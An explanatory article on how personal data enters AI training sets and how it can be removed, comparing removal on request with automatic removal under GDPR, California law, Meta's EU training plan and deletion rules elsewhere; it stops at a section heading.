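# Removing personal data from AI systems: on request or automatically

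## How personal data gets into AI systems and how it can be removed

The model behind a chatbot learns from a training set, a very large collection of text, images or other data. Much of that material concerns real, identifiable people, and companies seldom asked them first. Privacy laws, chiefly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), let people demand the deletion of some personal data. Removal on request happens only after the person, or someone acting for them, asks. Automatic removal follows a rule set by a legislator, a regulator or the company itself, and the person does not have to do anything. American states have tried both methods with criminal records, and researchers have counted how many people each one reaches. The comparison is harder with AI, partly because it is less clear where the data is and what removing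 it would mean.

Jana, an invented but ordinary example, is a 38-year-old nurse in Hamburg. In 2009 she wrote about her panic attacks on a health forum, under a nickname, and mentioned the clinic where she worked. In 2016 a friend posted a photograph of her on a public Instagram account. Last winter she started asking Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp about her medication. All of this may now have gone into Llama, Meta's family of models, but by different routes, and how much Meta knows about who she is varies greatly between them.

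### The routes into a training set

A forum post gets into an AI system's training data through web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree on common positions, lists news outlets, social media, forum discussions and personal websites as typical sources in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Meta trained one version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026), a presentation by Bortnikov and Gosten, two officials of Germany's federal privacy regulator. They think it is very hard to remove every personal reference from that much unstructured text and, when in doubt, would assume that some remain.

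The scraping company's data on Jana consists of a nickname, the name of a clinic and a paragraph about panic attacks. The company has no account for her and no address to write to. If she asks it to delete everything about her and gives her full name, a search for that name will miss the post.

Platform posts are different because they are tied to accounts. Meta began training on the public posts, comments, photos and captions of adult European users on 27 May 2025, including all those from past years, according to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a page of answers from Hamburg's data protection regulator. Account holders can object through a form without giving reasons, and one objection covers all of a user's linked accounts. But Jana's photograph is on her friend's account, so her own objection does not cover it. She can ask the friend to object or ask for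 the photo to be deleted. Someone with no Meta account has to use another form, which requires more detailed information and supporting documents.

Personal data also comes from conversations with the chatbot. The company knows which account typed the words, and they are often more private than anything the same person would post. In May 2025 the Hamburg regulator wrote that users had no way to object to training on these conversations. That seems to have changed. According to a September 2025 update to *AI hot mess*, a blog article by the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, Meta's objection form now covers "your interactions with AI" too. Pesch points out that Meta's privacy policy also extends to material other people give its AI. If a friend has Meta's software transcribe a voice message from Jana, her words reach Meta under the friend's account.

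### The places where removal can happen

Jana could get the forum to delete her post. This would keep future scrapers from collecting it there, but would not remove copies that companies have already taken. Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to the federal regulator, warns that language models can undermine the right to erasure because people can still extract personal data from a model after a website deletes it or a search engine stops listing it.

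A developer can also delete the post from its stored training set. The next model it trains will then learn nothing from that copy, but the current model will not change. Meta's objection form works this way. According to the Hamburg regulator's page, an objection has no effect on training that has already happened. This matters more the longer old models stay in use, and Meta cannot retire every copy of its models because it releases many of them for others to download and run.

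To remove personal data from the current model, the developer has to change the model itself. It can delete the data and train again from the beginning, which the respondents to the federal regulator's 2025 consultation regarded as the only effective form of deletion, but too expensive. It can also try machine unlearning, which alters the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Only 4% of the answers on this point in Bortnikov and Gosten's tally treated unlearning as usable. Pesch considers removal laborious but possible, contrary to what providers say, and warns that it may make other people's data easier to extract. A later section covers how well these methods work.

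The last place to act is the output, where a filter blocks certain answers but leaves the model unchanged. A chatbot might refuse to say anything about Jana while still containing everything it learned from her post. In the consultation, 76% of the answers favoured measures at this level. Some respondents said these measures treat the symptoms but are the only thing that currently works in practice. A filter doesn't protect Jana from people who have a copy of the model, because they can run it without the filter.

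### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

"As if the data had never been there" needs a more exact meaning, because training involves chance. A model usually starts from random settings and sees its examples in random order, so two training runs on identical data give two slightly different models. There is no single "model without Jana" to compare with. The usual ideal therefore compares probabilities:

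Pr[ U(A(D), D, S) ∈ T ] = Pr[ A(D ∖ S) ∈ T ], for every set T of possible models

- D is the original training set, and S is the part of it to remove, such as Jana's forum post. D ∖ S is everything in D except S.
- A is the training procedure. A(D) is the model it produces from D, and A(D ∖ S) is a model that it produces from scratch without S.
- U is the unlearning procedure. It takes the existing model, the training set and the part to remove, and produces an updated model.
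- T is any collection of models one cares to pick, ∈ means "is in", and Pr is the probability, given the random choices in training and unlearning.

Under the ideal of perfect retraining, a model updated to remove a post is exactly as likely to fall into any given set of models as a model that never saw the post. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces this ideal to work by Cao and Yang in 2015. The aim is to get the same result faster than by retraining, though some later definitions accept an approximate match. The paper's simplest example is a "model" that is just the total of n numbers. One person's number can be removed by subtracting it, without adding up the rest again. This doesn't work for a language model, because what it learned from one post is spread over billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) that all its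 other training text also shaped.

The equation covers only the data in S, and somebody has to decide what goes into S. If another forum user quoted Jana's post in full and the quotation stays in D, a perfectly unlearned model can still have learned about the panic attacks. Similarly, one respondent to the German consultation argued that if a developer removed every official picture of Mickey Mouse, the model would probably still have the concept from all the copies and references. The equation also doesn't guarantee secrecy. Cohen and colleagues note that anyone who sees the sum before and after a deletion can work out the deleted number.

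### What sets the removal off

Whatever prompts a company to remove personal data doesn't determine what it removes or from where. A company can promise "automatic" removal and mean only that it filters names out of answers, and a single letter from one person could in principle lead to a full retraining.

Removal can be triggered in a range of ways. At one end, a person fills in a form for a single company, such as Meta. This is an opt-out regime, in which training on a person's data goes ahead if they do nothing.

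A step closer to automatic removal is to let a person make a single request that reaches many companies. California already has something similar for the sale and sharing of personal data, though not for AI training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a person can have a browser or other software send an "opt-out preference signal" to the businesses they deal with.

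Some protections apply without anyone having to request them. The same Californian law has an opt-in rule that forbids a business to sell or share the data of someone it knows to be under 16 unless the young person agrees or, for a child under 13, a parent agrees. AB 2877, a bill before the legislature in 2024, proposed a similar rule for AI training. Companies can also set such rules for themselves. Meta, for example, says it trains only on content from adult users, and developers can strip names and phone numbers from scraped text before training.

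With a rule of this sort, people don't have to submit a request, but the company still has to recognise which data the rule covers. The Californian rule depends on the business knowing a user's age, and deliberately ignoring the age counts as knowing it. A platform can perhaps tell a user's age, but a company that has only a nickname and a paragraph from 2009 can't tell whether the data is covered, under either a rule or a request.

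### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a trained model contains such information, Jana's right to erasure applies to the model. Otherwise, she can make demands about the training set and a chatbot's output, but not about the model itself.

The Hamburg data protection regulator argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) that a language model does not itself contain personal data. The name "Mia Müller" goes into a model as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training only adjusts how strongly such fragments are linked in various contexts. The regulator held that neither the fragments nor these links identify a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number does. Researchers had already made models reproduce training data, but the regulator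 thought such attacks could take disproportionate effort or be illegal in Germany, and in either case would not count as a realistic means of identifying anyone. A well-known estimate put the cost of one attack at $200, but the regulator noted that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. It concluded that people's rights over their data cannot apply to the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

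The argument that a model contains no personal data because it stores only tokens is weak. A hard disk stores only bits, but a customer database on it isn't anonymous, because someone can get the information back out. The argument that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort is better, but it depends on extraction methods, which keep changing. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between, arguing that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the input and who has access to the output.

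In December 2024 the EDPB, answering questions from the Irish regulator, said that models are not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, it wrote, and information can relate to a person even in an encoded form that hides the connection. A model counts as anonymous only if, for any person whose data went into it, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of queries producing it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. This test is demanding because it covers every such person, including a single forum user whose post happens to be easy to extract. Regulators have to judge each case separately, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that a developer has tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice, for example, is not anonymous.

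An early version of California's AB 1008 listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist. A coalition of industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that deletion requests against them would be difficult or impossible to handle. The bill's author replied that a language model is effectively a form of compression, like a .zip file, and that a company could sell personal information inside one. The compromise replaced the mention of weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Willkie's *California enacts 17 AI bills in 2024* (2024).

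The compromise left a good deal open. Before the signing, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit organisation, had written to the governor that the bill did not define "artificial intelligence systems", leaving it unclear whether the term meant single models or the larger products around them. Another amendment probably matters more to someone like Jana. The draft would have stopped companies from treating scraped web pages as "publicly available", a category the CCPA does not count as personal information, but the bill's author agreed to remove that provision. The CCPA's right to deletion, as the committee describes it, covers information that a business collected from the consumer. If Jana lived in California, her forum post would quite possibly fall outside the right for both reasons, whatever the model's weights contain.

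European opinion has moved away from the Hamburg regulator's 2024 view, and the regulator itself seems to have dropped it. Two people who attended a court hearing in Cologne on 22 May 2025 about Meta's training plans told Pesch that the regulator abandoned the position there. One of them was on the plaintiff's side, and the official minutes don't record what the regulator said, so this is decent evidence but not a formal retraction. The court let Meta go ahead. In July 2025 the federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation by stating that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Of the 30 submissions it evaluated, a sixth held that language models are always anonymous, a sixth that they never are, and two thirds wanted a judgement by risk. More than half came from business, so they aren't a representative sample of legal opinion, but most favoured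 the EDPB's case-by-case approach. Pesch went further in a submission to the consultation, arguing that widely available general-purpose models are already personal data because users can get training data out of a chatbot with a prompt as simple as "Who is…".

The German regulators' joint conference, the DSK (2025), has suggested that legislators write specific rules for operating models that have memorised personal data. EU lawmakers are now rewriting parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's draft would have changed the definition of personal data, which HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026) criticised as too fundamental a change for a package meant to cut red tape. The member states' negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, keeps the existing definition, as White reported in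 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It also adds a new article, 88 bis, under which a company could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without consent. None of this is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. If the article is adopted, companies will have a firmer legal basis for running models that contain personal data. With the definition unchanged, whether Jana's right to erasure covers the data in a particular model would still depend on the EDPB's test, applied to each model separately.

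## The case for removal on request

Jana, the nurse in Hamburg, usually has to ask before a company will remove her data. Defenders of this design think requiring a request is useful. Their argument, parts of which come from economists, lawyers and regulators, starts from the fact that people want different things.

Jana wants her paragraph about panic attacks removed. Another member of the same forum may have written about her own so that strangers who have them would find the post, and might be pleased if a chatbot passed on her advice. Most of the other members probably never think about whether chatbots use their posts.

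If so, any uniform rule will be wrong for somebody, whether it deletes every health post, including those of the woman who wanted readers, or keeps them all, including Jana's. Requests let each of them decide for herself. Defenders see this as a matter of respect as well as results, because a company that deletes a woman's writing for her own good without consulting her is also making a decision about her. The weak point is that a company can't tell from silence whether someone is happy to be included or would object but has never heard of the form.

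Jana can also give the company information that it doesn't have and that no automatic rule could supply. She knows the nickname, the forum and the year of her post, and could perhaps log in to show that the account is hers. But she then has to tell the company that she wrote about the panic attacks, which it didn't know before.

Defenders of removal on request also point to what everyone else would lose if removal were automatic. Meta said in an announcement that it wants European posts so that its models can understand the "diverse nuances and complexities that make up European communities" (quoted in a letter to Meta from the Norwegian Consumer Council, 2025). If data is removed only on request, the training set stays nearly complete. This argument holds only if few people ask and those who do are not too different from the rest.

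### Why a small cost of asking might help

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made a general version of the argument in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, a 1982 paper about welfare benefits. A government can't see directly who needs a benefit. If claiming it takes some trouble, people with little need won't bother, and more of the money goes to people who need it. Nobody gains from the hours that claimants spend in a queue, but the better targeting can outweigh that waste.

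A company can't see who minds being in its training set. Suppose it holds posts by 1,000 people (the figures are invented). Of these, 100 value removal at €50 each and the other 900 at €1 each. Each removal costs everyone else a total of €5, through handling and a slightly worse model. Filling in the request form costs a person €3 in time and bother.

The 100 ask because removal is worth €50 to them and asking takes €3 of bother, while the 900 don't ask because they would gain only €1. Each removal yields 50 − 3 − 5 = €42, so the total gain is €4,200. Automatic removal for all 1,000 people brings them €5,900 and costs everyone else €5,000, which leaves €900. An effortless form would also leave €900, because the 900 would then ask too, and each of their removals would cost others €5. The €3 of bother therefore raises the total gain from €900 to €4,200 by deterring the 900 from asking.

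Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 people find the form much harder because they read poorly, work two jobs or need somebody's help, and that asking costs them €60. None of them will ask, however much they mind. The result depends on how many of the 100 people who mind most are in this group.

| Situation | People who ask | Gain from removal on request | Gain from automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
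| Asking costs everyone €3 | 100 | €4,200 | €900 |
| Asking costs €60 for 20 of the 100 who mind | 80 | €3,360 | €900 |
| Asking costs €60 for 80 of the 100 who mind | 20 | €840 | €900 |
| Asking costs everyone €3, but each removal costs others only €1 | 100 | €4,600 | €4,900 |

If people who struggle with forms are no more likely than others to mind, 20 of the 100 drop out and removal on request still does much better. It does worse if 80 drop out, which could happen if poor people both have more trouble with forms and have more to hide, such as debts or illness. With these figures, at least 22 of the 100 have to complete a request for removal on request to do better. That threshold is fairly low, but the calculation treats a euro as worth the same to everyone, and a poor person may be willing to pay only €50 to avoid a harm that a rich person would pay €500 to avoid.

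Forms and privacy policies are hardest for people who read with difficulty. In the classic welfare example, by contrast, a queue discourages the right people, because an hour of waiting costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings than a badly paid one.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, which occurs even without inequality. A cost of asking helps only by preventing removals that cost others more than they are worth to the person. If one person's removal costs others €1, there are no such removals to prevent, and the €300 that the 100 people spend on the form is wasted. Deleting a post from a stored training set before the next training run may well cost this little, but retraining a whole model for one person would cost more. The screening argument is therefore much stronger for changes to an existing model than for cleaning the data that will go into the next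 one.

### Legitimate interest and the right to object

The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal bases. One is consent, which would make AI training opt-in. AI developers mostly prefer another, legitimate interest, which doesn't require them to ask people first. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explained how regulators should apply the three-step test for legitimate interest to AI models.

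1. The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot that helps users can qualify.
2. It must need the personal data. If it could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none, the test fails.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This is the balancing test.

In the balancing test, a regulator considers how sensitive the data is, what harm could follow and what people could reasonably have expected. Whether the data was public matters but isn't decisive. When Jana wrote her post in 2009, she could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. The Norwegian Consumer Council makes a similar argument about old Facebook posts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, partly because users could not reasonably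 expect it, and the Council thinks the same reasoning covers AI training.

A company can strengthen its case for using personal data by reducing the effect on people. The EDPB suggests measures such as a waiting period between collecting data and training on it, and an unconditional opt-out from the start. Removal on request therefore has a second function in European law, because offering an opt-out counts in a company's favour when a regulator decides whether the company may use anyone's data, including the data of people who never opt out.

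When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 gives a person the right to object at any time "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company then has to stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If it has none, the person can also demand erasure. So Jana would have to explain why the post troubles her, and the company could still refuse. The GDPR gives people an unconditional right to object only for direct marketing. Meta's form asks for no reasons, which goes further than Article 21 requires.

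### Meta's European training plan

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises it for the whole EU, that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC found problems, and Meta paused the plan in June, according to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). In September the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion so that authorities across Europe would work from the same criteria, and the EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 in December. Meta then revised its plan and set 27 May 2025 as the starting date.

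The Irish regulator made recommendations before the start. By its account, Meta made these changes:

- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them a longer notice period.
- It simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps and in every European country concerned. The form was available for more than a year.
- It told users that they could keep old posts out of training by switching them from public to private.
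- It updated its methods for stripping out identifying details and filtering training data, as well as its output filters.
- It revised its legal and risk assessments.

The regulator also required Meta to report on how well these safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. It did not require consent, so the data of people who did nothing remained in the training set.

The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, in Germany, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an injunction against Meta's training plan, and the court refused it on 23 May. In the court's preliminary view, Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder method that would work equally well, and the notices and the chance to opt out counted in its favour. These were summary proceedings, so the ruling doesn't finally settle whether the training was lawful, but it shows how much weight a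 court can give to an opt-out that most people won't use.

### The proposed Article 88c

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this arrangement into the GDPR. The proposed Article 88c would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, and in return would give people more information and an unconditional right to object. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) describes this as a bargain that gives developers a clearer legal basis and people a stronger right than they have under Article 21. Barczentewicz, who wrote for the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, supports the bargain. ICLE wrote in its comments to the Commission that the package "moves in the right direction".

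The digital rights network EDRi thinks people would gain little from a special article on legitimate interest for AI. Its paper *Beyond Simplification* points out that existing law already lets companies rely on legitimate interest for AI, case by case. Regulators and courts could read a special article as a presumption that AI training is lawful. Objections would also be hard to sustain, because people often don't know whether a training set includes their data, and a company can argue that it can't accommodate them without undermining the whole system. An unconditional right to object would solve part of this, since the company would have no grounds to refuse, but it wouldn't help people who don't know they have anything to object to.

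In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, supported the AI provision in a joint opinion as long as safeguards were in place, according to Agence Europe (2026), a Brussels news service. In April the member states explicitly opposed the provision in the EU Council. The news service reported their decision as definitive, but it lasted about six months.

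The Council's text of 21 May left the article out and moved much of its content to a recital, a non-binding passage that guides interpretation. It also dropped the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz complained that both sides of the bargain had gone, leaving companies and the public with the ordinary balancing test and Opinion 28/2024. In September, industry groups called the article's removal one of the "most consequential departures" from the Commission's proposal and asked for it to be restored, in IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026). A leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council presidency, restored the article the same month, according to *AI* (2026) by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb.

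The position that member states adopted on 21 October restores the AI basis, now as Article 88 bis, but not the unconditional right to object. Cornelißen reports that the ordinary Article 21 right would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. noyb replies that people already have this right. That is true where a company relies on legitimate interest, so the new wording would add something only where it relies on another basis, such as a contract. noyb also says that AI processing would become lawful automatically, which seems too strong, because according to Cornelißen the balancing test stays. Still, the Commission had offered the unconditional right in exchange for the AI basis, and the member states have kept only the AI basis, which developers wanted.

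Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. This was not a vote against AI training, since noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article, and the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen mention concern trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

The article is still only a proposal, because the European Parliament has yet to take its own position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) found Parliament's political groups far apart in early October. The Socialists and Democrats reject what they call deregulation, while groups on the right want the package to go further. Some of the people who would have to apply the rules also object. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that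 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The survey is small and covers one industry, but most respondents opposed a change that might benefit their employers.

### Notice, timing and people without accounts

The screening argument depends on people knowing they can ask. Someone who has never heard of the form can't use it, however much they want their data removed. Notices can also mislead people who do read them. According to the Norwegian Consumer Council, a notification told WhatsApp users that Meta would not train on their conversations with its AI, but the linked terms said that it could.

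Defenders answer with better notices and simpler forms, as the Irish regulator did. This is in some tension with the screening argument, because a form that takes no effort no longer separates people who mind from people who hardly care. But defenders don't need to make the form effortless. In the example where 80 of the 100 people who mind most face a cost of €60, lowering that cost to €40, perhaps with plain language or help by telephone, would be enough for all 80 to ask. The total gain would then rise from €840 to €1,240, more than automatic removal achieves. Whether real notices have anything like this effect is an empirical question, on which noyb has surveyed Meta's users.

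Timing is harder to fix. The Norwegian Consumer Council accused Meta of turning 27 May 2025 into a deadline, although Article 21 lets people object "at any time". People could still formally object after that date, but since a later objection affects only future training, the date mattered a great deal in practice. Defenders can point to the long notice period and to the EDPB's idea of a pause between collection and training. A pause helps people who already know what they want, but not a woman who leaves a violent partner in 2027 and only then needs her old posts and photographs removed.

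The defence is weakest for people who have no account. Meta has a separate, more demanding form for them, so the Norwegian Consumer Council went a little too far when it wrote that they and people who appear in someone else's photographs could not opt out at all. Better notice doesn't help much either. Meta can message every account holder, but a company that scraped Jana's post from a forum has no address for her. As noyb points out, Article 88 bis would also let companies use the data of people who were never their customers.

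The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) offers a partial remedy in its draft recitals. They include, among the safeguards that should count in the balancing test, whether a developer respects technical signals in an online service that limit the use of its data for AI. A forum could mark its pages this way, and Jana would not need to contact every AI company separately. But the forum's operator would decide whether to do it, and the signal would come too late for existing copies.

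## The case for removal without a request

Suppose 20 AI companies have scraped the forum where Jana wrote about her panic attacks. In the last section's calculation, removal was worth €50 to each of the 100 people who minded most, and a form cost them €3. If getting a post out of all 20 training sets is worth €50, each of the 20 forms is worth €2.50 on average but costs €3 to complete, so none of the 100 will ask, even if they all find the form easy.

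Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023) that rights such as access, objection and erasure can be at most "a supporting actor" in privacy law, and that the law must rely mainly on duties companies have to meet whether or not anyone complains. Solove and Hartzog (2024) call these approaches the individual control model and the societal structure model. Removal on request fits the first model, and automatic removal fits the second.

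### Why rights do not scale

A person has to use each right separately with every company that holds their data, and again as the company collects more. Most people couldn't name these companies. Solove cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that just reading the relevant privacy notices would take a person more than 200 hours a year.

Solove also thinks Google's figures show how few people make the effort to request removal. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people could ask search engines to remove certain results for their names. Google received about 800,000 requests in the following year, and the number then settled at around 500,000 a year, or roughly one for every 900 people in the EU. But most people probably have no search result they want removed, so a low number of requests shows an uptake gap only if one also knows how many people were entitled to removal.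 Erasure is one of the most frequently exercised data protection rights, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

Solove doubts that people would use their rights well even if they had the time. The benefit of posting something is immediate, while the risk is vague and changes later. A photograph used to show only what was in the frame, but now the file may record the place and time, and software can often identify the people pictured.

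Using a right to erasure also does little for anyone else. If Jana gets her post deleted, the company goes on using the posts of the other forum members. By contrast, a court that agrees with one person that a law violates free speech may strike the law down for everybody.

If Jana could send one request to all 20 companies, asking would cost €3 again and the 100 people would ask. The lack of time is therefore as much an argument for a single request as for automatic removal. The main argument for automatic removal is that a single request would not help people who have never heard of AI training, or who can't foresee what a post will reveal in ten years.

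### Rights as a trap

Solove regards privacy rights as useful but weak, while the law professor Ari Waldman thinks they do harm. In *Privacy's Rights Trap* (2022), he argued that rights teach people to see privacy as their own responsibility rather than the company's, and that they crowd out better laws. Companies also decide what the rights amount to in practice, for instance by designing the forms.

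Companies can use people's privacy rights in their own defence. Waldman's *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* has several examples from American courts. When users sued Facebook over face recognition in *Patel v. Facebook*, its lawyers argued that the users had known what data the company collected and how to opt out. The argument didn't get Facebook out of the case, which it later settled for $650 million.

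The Cologne court's ruling on Meta's training plan is better evidence for Waldman's argument, because the objection form in that case helped Meta use the data of everyone who didn't fill it in.

Solove has a similar worry. When California's privacy regulator ran an advertisement telling people that the ball was in their court, he replied on the blog TeachPrivacy that this gives people a job they are ill-equipped to do and leads others to blame them when they fail.

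Waldman's claim that rights crowd out better laws fits the United States better than Europe. Waldman found that nearly all recent American privacy bills combined individual rights with internal compliance procedures. The GDPR also grants rights, but it gives companies a separate duty to erase data.

### Data that reveals other people

Solove uses the board game Clue (Cluedo in Europe) to explain a further problem. One of six suspects is the murderer. A company's records list five of them as innocent and Colonel Mustard as guilty. Mustard demands that the company delete his entry, but anyone who sees the other five can still work out that he did it. To protect him, the company would have to turn the five innocent people back into suspects, and they would have good reason to object.

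Something similar happens in AI training. Suppose thousands of nurses write about night shifts and panic attacks, and a model learns that the two often go together. An insurer using the model could then suspect panic attacks in any nurse who works nights, including Jana, even if her own post was never in the training set.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that companies collect data about some people mainly to find patterns they can apply to everyone with the same characteristics. Jana's rights concern only what a company does with her data. They give her no say over what it learns about her from other nurses, or about other nurses from her. Viljoen wants more democratic institutions to govern how companies collect and use data.

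This supports automatic removal less than it may seem to. The pattern stays in the model whether a company deletes Jana's post automatically or on request. Viljoen also wants to encourage data collection that benefits society, so a public body that followed this approach might keep the nurses' posts to study working conditions.

### What the campaigners ask for

The campaign group noyb wants opt-in rather than automatic removal, and complains that Meta didn't ask for consent in advance. By August 2025 it had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, was considering a class action, and had calculated that damages of €500 per user would total about €137 billion. The Norwegian Consumer Council's argument also supports opt-in, because if Meta can't rely on legitimate interest, it will probably have to ask for consent.

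Under opt-in, a user's posts enter the training set only if the user agrees. With automatic removal, they may enter, and a rule removes them later, perhaps after a fixed number of years or when a regulator finds that the company broke the law. noyb describes Meta's training as irreversible, so later removal would be too late to undo it.

The two designs are nearly the same for scraped data. A company that has no address for Jana can't ask for her consent, so under opt-in it would have to recognise her post and leave it out. The difference is much bigger on Meta's platforms, where the company can ask every user directly. Solove prefers opt-in to opt-out, but expects companies to get the consent they want. Many people, for example, accept cookies because that is the quickest way to reach a web page.

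### The duty to erase in European law

European law already has an automatic rule. Article 17(1) of the GDPR, whose official title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to obtain erasure. The same sentence continues with "and", and puts on the company an "obligation to erase personal data without undue delay". Both halves apply in the same six situations:

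- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected or used it.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the company has no overriding grounds to continue.
- The company has processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- The company collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

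Withdrawing consent and objecting require the person to act, but the other four situations can arise without their knowledge.

A dispute in Budapest tested whether the company's duty to erase personal data applies without a request. In 2020 the district of Újpest decided to pay support to residents whom the pandemic had made vulnerable. To check who qualified, it obtained identity data and social security numbers from the State Treasury and a government office and put them in a database without properly informing the people concerned. Hungary's data protection authority investigated after a tip-off. In April 2021 it fined the district and ordered it to erase the data of everyone who qualified for the money but hadn't applied.

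The district replied that only those people could ask for erasure. Hungary's supreme court had taken this view in an earlier judgment, but the constitutional court set that judgment aside. The Budapest High Court still had doubts and referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

The CJEU sided with the authority on 14 March 2024, in *Case C‑46/23* (2024). It read the "and" in Article 17(1) as joining two independent rules. People often don't know that an organisation has their data, and then only the organisation can tell that it has to erase it. If regulators had to wait for a request, the organisation could go on unlawfully using the data of people who hadn't made one. A regulator that finds a breach must remedy it even if nobody has asked, as the court also stressed in its press release, *Protection of personal data* (2024). This applies whether the organisation got the data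 from the person or from somewhere else, which matters for scraping.

The ruling covers only data that an organisation has processed unlawfully. It would help people whose data is in an AI training set if a regulator found the training unlawful, but the Irish regulator let Meta's plan go ahead and the Cologne court thought it probably lawful. Under Opinion 28/2024, a regulator that did find a breach could order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the training set or, if that isn't possible and the order is proportionate, the whole set or the model itself.

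Jana's post may have a better chance than most because it concerns her health. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process health data, and legitimate interest alone doesn't lift the ban. The ban has an exception for data a person has "manifestly" made public, and a company would surely say a forum post qualifies. Jana could answer that she wrote under a nickname and never meant to publish a medical fact about herself. If a regulator agreed with her in a case about the forum, every member with a similar post would benefit.

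Copies are harder to remove automatically. Under Article 17(2), an organisation that must erase data it has published also has to take reasonable steps to tell others who hold copies that the person "has requested" the erasure. If the forum deleted its old health posts without a request, this rule would not clearly oblige it to tell the companies that had scraped them.

### Deletion rules in China, India and the United States

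Other countries have automatic duties too, and they differ in what the person can do.

| Rule | When the holder must delete | What the person can do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 47 | The purpose is fulfilled, the service or storage period ends, the person withdraws consent, or the processing was unlawful | Ask for deletion if the holder hasn't done it | November 2021 |
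| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 | A large platform has had no contact with the user for three years | Log in to stop the deletion | May 2027, on the original timetable |
| United States: children's online privacy rule (COPPA) | The company no longer reasonably needs the data | Parents can ask for deletion sooner | 2013, with stricter terms from April 2026 |

The Chinese article comes closest to what Solove recommends. The company has to delete the data without waiting for a request, and the person can request deletion if it doesn't. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing and securing it. If a trained model contained personal information that its developer couldn't remove, a strict reading of the article would require the developer to stop using the model.

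India's rule has a fixed time limit and covers e-commerce and social media companies with at least 20 million registered users in India, and gaming companies with at least five million. They must warn users at least 48 hours before deleting their data. But India's data protection act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so the rule wouldn't help someone in Jana's position.

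The American rule covers data that online services collect from children under 13. A 2025 amendment forbids companies to keep this data indefinitely and requires them to have a written retention policy. An older American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, works more like an output filter, and it applies without a request. As Solove describes it, credit reporting agencies may keep old records, but in certain cases they can't report a bankruptcy after ten years, or a lawsuit, judgment or criminal record after seven.

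A fixed period is easier to enforce than a rule that data must be deleted once it is no longer needed. An AI developer can always say that it needs old posts for its next model. Solove warns that limits on keeping data become empty promises when nobody checks them rigorously. A regulator can check a three-year or seven-year limit by looking at dates, which is also how Clean Slate laws clear many criminal records. But the same number of years applies to a harmless photograph and to a paragraph about panic attacks.

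### Orders to delete a model

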